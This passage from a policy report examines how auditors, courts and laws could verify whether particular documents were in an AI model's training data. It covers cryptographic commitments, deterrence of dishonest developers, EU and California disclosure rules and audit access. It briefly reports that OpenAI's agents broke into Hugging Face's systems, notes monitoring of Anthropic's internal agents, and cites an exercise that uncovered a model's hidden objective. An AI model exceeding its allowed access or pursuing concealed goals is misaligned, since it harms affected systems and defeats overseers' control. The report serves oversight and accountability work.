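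Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. This made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins. But fine-tuning the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, on the missing proteins restored its performance and cost only $47 to $79.

*DETER* (2026) adds suppression, which uses text on the unwanted subject to push the model away from learning it. In tests on medical knowledge with models of up to about a billion parameters, suppression made the subject harder to relearn, and combining it with filtering worked better than suppression alone. A true "yes" can therefore mislead an auditor too, because a developer might have used the virology protocol to make the model worse at virology. The commitment should record how training used an item, and an auditor who worries about a capability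 has to test for it directly.

### Making a lie too expensive

Safeguards that can miss a single document may still deter a developer from lying. Choi and colleagues assume a developer that lies only if it will probably get away with it, which cryptographers call a covert adversary. They point out that a government replaying every training run in full would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Random checks take less computing power, and employees can report what the checks miss.

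Suppose that hiding the protocol is worth $20 million to a developer and the fine for doing so is $200 million. Suppose also that a regulator replays a random 1 percent of the steps in every run, and that each employee who knows about the protocol has a 3 percent chance of reporting it. Finally, assume that these chances are independent and that replaying a dishonest step always exposes it.

If ten employees know and the protocol is in ten training steps, the chance of detection is

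1 − 0.99¹⁰ × 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 33%.

The expected fine is about $67 million, more than three times the gain, so lying doesn't pay. If one engineer adds the protocol in a single step, the chance is

1 − 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 4%.

The expected fine is then about $8 million, and lying pays. To change that, the fine would have to exceed $500 million.

Most of the deterrence in the first case comes from the employees. If the regulator audited only one run in five, chosen at random, the expected fine would fall from $67 million to about $55 million. Employees can also report things that no replay of the declared run would show, such as an earlier run, a teacher model or a missing phase. They would be more likely to report if they were protected from dismissal and received a share of the fine.

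Fines also have limits. A company cannot pay more than it has, so a $500 million fine does little to deter a start-up with $30 million. A developer that expects to win a valuable market may also decide the risk is worth taking. Personal liability for the executives who sign the commitment, or a ban on selling the model, could deter developers that a fine would not.

| Strategy | Safeguards that would expose it | What can still get through |
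|---|---|---|
| Starting from weights trained on undeclared data | starting weights generated from a public seed, or records for the base model | base models whose developers made no commitment |
| Training on the outputs of a model that saw the item | labels for generated text, the same question about the teacher's corpus, a record of any probabilities used | unidentified AI text from the web, teachers without a commitment |
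| Leaving out later phases | matching weight hashes from each phase to the next, up to the released model | extra training hidden inside a declared phase |
| Padding the commitment with unused data | a log of sampled data, replay of the named step | a short item whose effect is smaller than the numerical noise |
| Committing after the fact | a dated entry in a public log before release | items the developer left out because it expected the question |
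| Certifying one model and deploying another | a public hash of the weights, hardware attestation, test prompts from ordinary accounts | small changes to an online model between tests |
| Refusing or delaying answers | blinded questions, deadlines, treating silence as a "yes" | a developer that accepts the penalty for silence |

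## What laws, courts and audits require developers to disclose

A dishonest developer has no reason to publish a commitment or answer an auditor's questions unless someone can compel it. As of December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States appears to require either. Current disclosure laws require general descriptions of training data. Anyone who wants to verify whether a particular document was in the training data usually has to sue the developer or persuade it to allow an inspection.

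*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes documentation about a dataset from access to the data itself. The most limited form of access, which the paper calls "membership access", only reveals whether a given document is in the dataset. The training-data duties it lists from the EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 require only documentation.

| Route | Who can ask | Level of detail | Who checks the answer |
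|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act summary | nobody; the developer publishes it | main datasets and most-scraped websites | the AI Office, but not for individual works |
| California's AB 2013 | nobody; the developer publishes it | general description of datasets | the law sets up no checks |
| TRAIN Act (proposed) | copyright owners | their own works | nobody, unless the owner sues |
| US frontier-AI bills (proposed) | a federal regulator | mainly what models can do | government evaluators |
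| Copyright lawsuit | the parties to the case | individual works | the other side's experts |
| Voluntary audit | auditors the developer admits | whatever the two sides agree | the auditors |

### The EU's public summary

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary covers every phase from pre-training to fine-tuning, but leaves out documents that a system only retrieves while answering. Providers don't have to disclose individual works.

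Suppose the virology protocol was on a small laboratory's website. If it reached the developer through Common Crawl, the summary would only have to name Common Crawl as a public dataset. If the developer's own crawler collected it, the developer would have to list the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content, which would probably not include the laboratory's. For licensed data, the developer states only that it has licences and whether they cover text, images or other media. It reports the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, the middle one covering 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Open Future, which had proposed precise figures, criticises these broad ranges in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*.

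The Commission also recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they trained on protected works from a website missing from the list. This is the closest the EU rules come to disclosure about a specific item, but it is voluntary and covers whole websites.

Two of the template's requirements address ways a developer could mislead an auditor without giving a false proof. A company that becomes the provider of a modified model must name the original model and link to its summary, if one exists. A developer that trains on another model's output must name that model. If that model isn't on the market, the developer must also describe it and, in some cases, its training data.

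The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the notice rules out work-by-work checks of whether a developer used specific content. Authors who suspect a developer used their work must prove it in court, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*.

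The duty to publish a summary of training content took effect in August 2025, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that enforcement was to begin a year later. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries in January 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 by 7 August, with about 20 missing. None of the 39 listed the websites the developer had crawled. Most of the developers said they used Common Crawl but not which release, so outsiders can't look up which pages the developers might have received.

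The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including some that had not published a summary. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so an employee who knows a summary is false can report it.

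The lack of information about individual works can decide a case. *Like Company v Google* is the first dispute over generative AI and copyright to reach the EU's top court, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026). It concerns a Hungarian publisher's news articles and Google's Gemini chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (November 2026), the court's adviser considered the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The opinion does not bind the court.

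The EU could still ask developers to disclose more. A task force of France's advisory council on copyright, CSPLA (2024), argued that the AI Act does not rule out a list of the protected content used. The Commission has since opened a consultation on AI and copyright, including possible new measures, with a deadline of 3 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

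### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 3111*, the main provision of AB 2013, has required developers to post information about the data used to train any generative AI system released since 2022 that they offer to Californians. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) lists 12 required disclosures, including the sources or owners of the data and the number of data points. Developers must also say whether the data includes copyrighted material, but a novelist can't learn from a "yes" whether their own book was included.

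Developers' answers are declarations, and Conventus Law notes that the law contains no compliance mechanism and doesn't define the "high-level" summary it requires. Outsiders can't fill the gap by testing the model either, because querying it cannot show whether people consented to the use of their data, as Shen and colleagues point out.

The encyclopedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* reports that commentators at the Institute for Law & AI consider xAI's trade-secret argument against the law weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to comply.

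### The TRAIN Act and the frontier bills

The proposed TRAIN Act would give copyright owners in the United States a way to ask about their own works. Under the version that Senator Peter Welch and colleagues introduced in July 2025, the procedure would be:

1. The owner swears that they believe in good faith that the developer trained on their work, and that they want the records to protect their rights.
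2. The clerk of a federal court issues a subpoena, without the owner having to file a lawsuit first.
3. The developer hands over copies of the works it used, or records that identify them with certainty.
4. If the developer does not comply, a court may presume that it copied the work, and the developer has to prove otherwise.

This would help a novelist but not a safety auditor who has no rights in the virology protocol. An evaluator who owns the copyright in a private benchmark could use it, but would have to identify the benchmark to the developer. The bill also does not define what counts as a match. The presumption penalises a developer that does not reply, but a developer that falsely replies that it has no such records can be caught only if the owner sues. If the developer had made a cryptographic commitment to its training corpus, the owner could at least demand proof that the work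 was not in that corpus.

Members of Congress have also proposed the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which address frontier AI more broadly. None is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would be well placed to search a training corpus, but the proposals focus on what models can do, so whether they checked for a single document would probably depend on what the regulator decided to investigate.

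### Inspecting training data in a lawsuit

Lawsuits currently give outsiders the most detailed answers. In the United States, each side must give the other relevant evidence before trial, and a protective order limits who can see confidential material. In 2024, for example, authors suing OpenAI in California agreed to inspect its training data in a secure room at its San Francisco office. The data would be on a computer without internet access, and the reviewers could take notes but not copy the data into them.

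*The New York Times* and the *Daily News* sued OpenAI separately, and OpenAI gave them two virtual machines on which their lawyers and experts could search its training data for their articles. The lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours searching in the first weeks of November 2024. Then OpenAI's engineers erased the search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the files, but without the original folder structure and many file names. The publishers' lawyers told the court that they could not tell from the recovered files where OpenAI had used the articles, so they had to redo the work.

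The lawyers did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the results on purpose, but argued that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own data. OpenAI replied that the publishers had requested the machine change that caused the problem, and that it had no reason to think any files were lost.

An inspection can establish more than an exclusion proof can, because experts can look for paraphrases and partial copies and adjust their method as they learn more. But inspections are slow and expensive, and the protective order usually keeps the details confidential, so an evaluator who wants to know whether the same corpus contained a benchmark question has to start again.

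Inspection also depends on the data still existing. In a case brought by authors, OpenAI's lawyers disclosed that the company had deleted two datasets of books, Books1 and Books2, in 2022. If OpenAI had cryptographically committed to the datasets and kept the tree and its secret key, it could still prove whether a particular book was in them.

### What auditors get to see

Voluntary audits focus on safety, and the developer decides what auditors can access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

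They recommend giving auditors access to training processes, model internals, staff, and records of how the company uses its computing power. That access would be enough for auditors to ask about the virology protocol, because the risks they want audits to cover include deliberate misuse. They do not include copyright among those risks, so a publisher could not count on such an audit to look for its books.

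*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases of inspectors working inside developers' offices, neither of which concerned training data. In March 2026, one employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

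The OpenAI investigation shows how narrow access can be. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

Goyal and colleagues also tested how much auditors gain from access to a model's internals, more queries to the model (which the paper calls "data") and more computing power. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to internals when auditors measured bias. Access to internals was decisive when auditors had to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real answer or its answer to a different input. Both tests used small classifiers, and none of the experiments gave auditors a training corpus. More direct evidence comes from an exercise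 the paper cites, in which a team with the weights and training data found a model's hidden objective, but a team that could only query the model did not.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to admit outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend that these evaluators begin with security controls, model alignment and the monitoring of AI agents. They also recommend that developers give evaluators any other information they request unless there is a specific reason to refuse. Under those terms, an evaluator could ask to search the training corpus.

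Illinois's SB 315 goes further than voluntary access by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. But the audit covers compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, which are published plans for managing catastrophic risks.

### Where a commitment could be published

No leading developer appears to have published a cryptographic commitment to its training corpus. The closest established practice is model signing, but the signature covers only the weights. Many developers describe their training data in a model card, but Meiklejohn and colleagues observe that nothing prevents a publisher from lying in one.

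An AI bill of materials could link a model to a secret training corpus. The two main formats for software bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, can already describe datasets and models and attach hashes to them. SPDX has a standard "trainedOn" link from a model to a dataset. For a secret corpus, the dataset entry could contain the same root, VRF public key and matching rule as the developer's entry in a public log, and give that entry's location. The formats would need an agreed way to label the root, because software designed for ordinary file hashes could not recompute it. The developer could then sign the whole document, including the hash of the model's weights. The signature would make it hard for the developer to deny later that it had claimed to train this model on this corpus, though the claim could still be false.

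Developers could publish a SHA-256 root without waiting for a new standard. The EU template has optional fields for extra information, and the root is only 64 characters long in hexadecimal.

### How a legal duty could be written

A workable duty to answer questions about training data would need at least these rules:

1. **Commitment.** The developer publishes the root of its pre-training corpus before training begins. It adds a dated commitment for each later batch of data and completes the list before releasing the model.
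2. **Matching.** A regulator or standards body sets the canonical form and run length. The rule in force when the developer commits continues to apply to that model.
3. **Auditors.** The law names who may ask, such as the regulator, court-appointed experts and accredited evaluators. Authors could apply through a collecting society, an organisation that manages rights for many authors.
4. **Limits.** Each model has a yearly quota, perhaps 10,000 items across all auditors. The regulator approves each list.
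5. **Answers.** The developer replies by a deadline, with a proof, and states the matching rule.
6. **Retention.** The developer keeps the text, the keys and the training log until ten years after it withdraws the model, except for text it has to delete by law.
7. **Inspection.** An approved inspector checks the link between the corpus and the model.

The retention period should start when a model is withdrawn, because disputes can arise for as long as people use it. US copyright owners generally have three years to sue after a claim arises, so a ten-year retention period leaves a wide margin.

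The main reason to introduce such a duty soon is that a developer cannot backdate a commitment. A root published in 2027 would still be useful in 2032, when inspectors may have much better ways to check which data produced a model. If the developer publishes nothing, later auditors will have to trust whatever corpus it shows them. Committing to whole documents would also add little to the cost of training, apart from staff and inspections.

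### Objections and simpler means

Developers would object that the answers reveal trade secrets. The root reveals nothing about the sources, and a few thousand answers to approved auditors would probably give competitors less information than the list of websites that the EU already requires developers to publish. Legal exposure is harder to avoid, because every "yes" to a rights holder is potential evidence in a lawsuit. The Law Society of Ireland raises a similar concern about the EU summaries. Lawmakers could limit the duty to safety auditors and benchmark evaluators at first, and leave copyright questions to the courts. A narrower duty would be easier to pass but would leave authors no better off than they are now.

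The burden on small developers is mostly paperwork. Hashing a few gigabytes of fine-tuning data takes seconds, but answering auditors and keeping records for ten years requires staff. A size threshold would help but leave gaps. California's SB 53, a safety law for frontier developers, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The same threshold would exempt DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was trained with about 10²⁵. It might be better to require every commercial developer to publish a root hash and keep its data, but require only large developers to answer routine questions.

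A more serious problem is that a regulator or journalist could easily take a valid exclusion proof to mean that the model never learned from the virology protocol, even if nobody has checked which data the developer used. Shen and colleagues describe a similar "enforcement gap" between what disclosure laws require and what anyone verifies. The law should therefore require each answer to state whether an inspector has checked the link between the data and the model, and how much of the training the inspector replayed.

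Escrow would be simpler than private proofs. The developer would deposit an encrypted copy of the corpus with an independent body, and a court or regulator could have it opened. Inspectors could then search for paraphrases and translations as well as exact matches. But the deposit would attract thieves, particularly if one body held several developers' data. A dishonest developer could also deposit a false corpus, just as it could commit to one.

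Inspecting the data directly at the developer's office avoids the extra copy. This is probably the better choice if auditors have only a few questions a year, and the embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI show that companies will admit outsiders, at least for narrow purposes. Inspectors would still need a dated root to confirm that the developer had not changed the corpus before they arrived. A sensible first law could therefore require only the root, data retention and access for inspectors. Lawmakers could add private proofs once there are too many questions for inspectors to handle.
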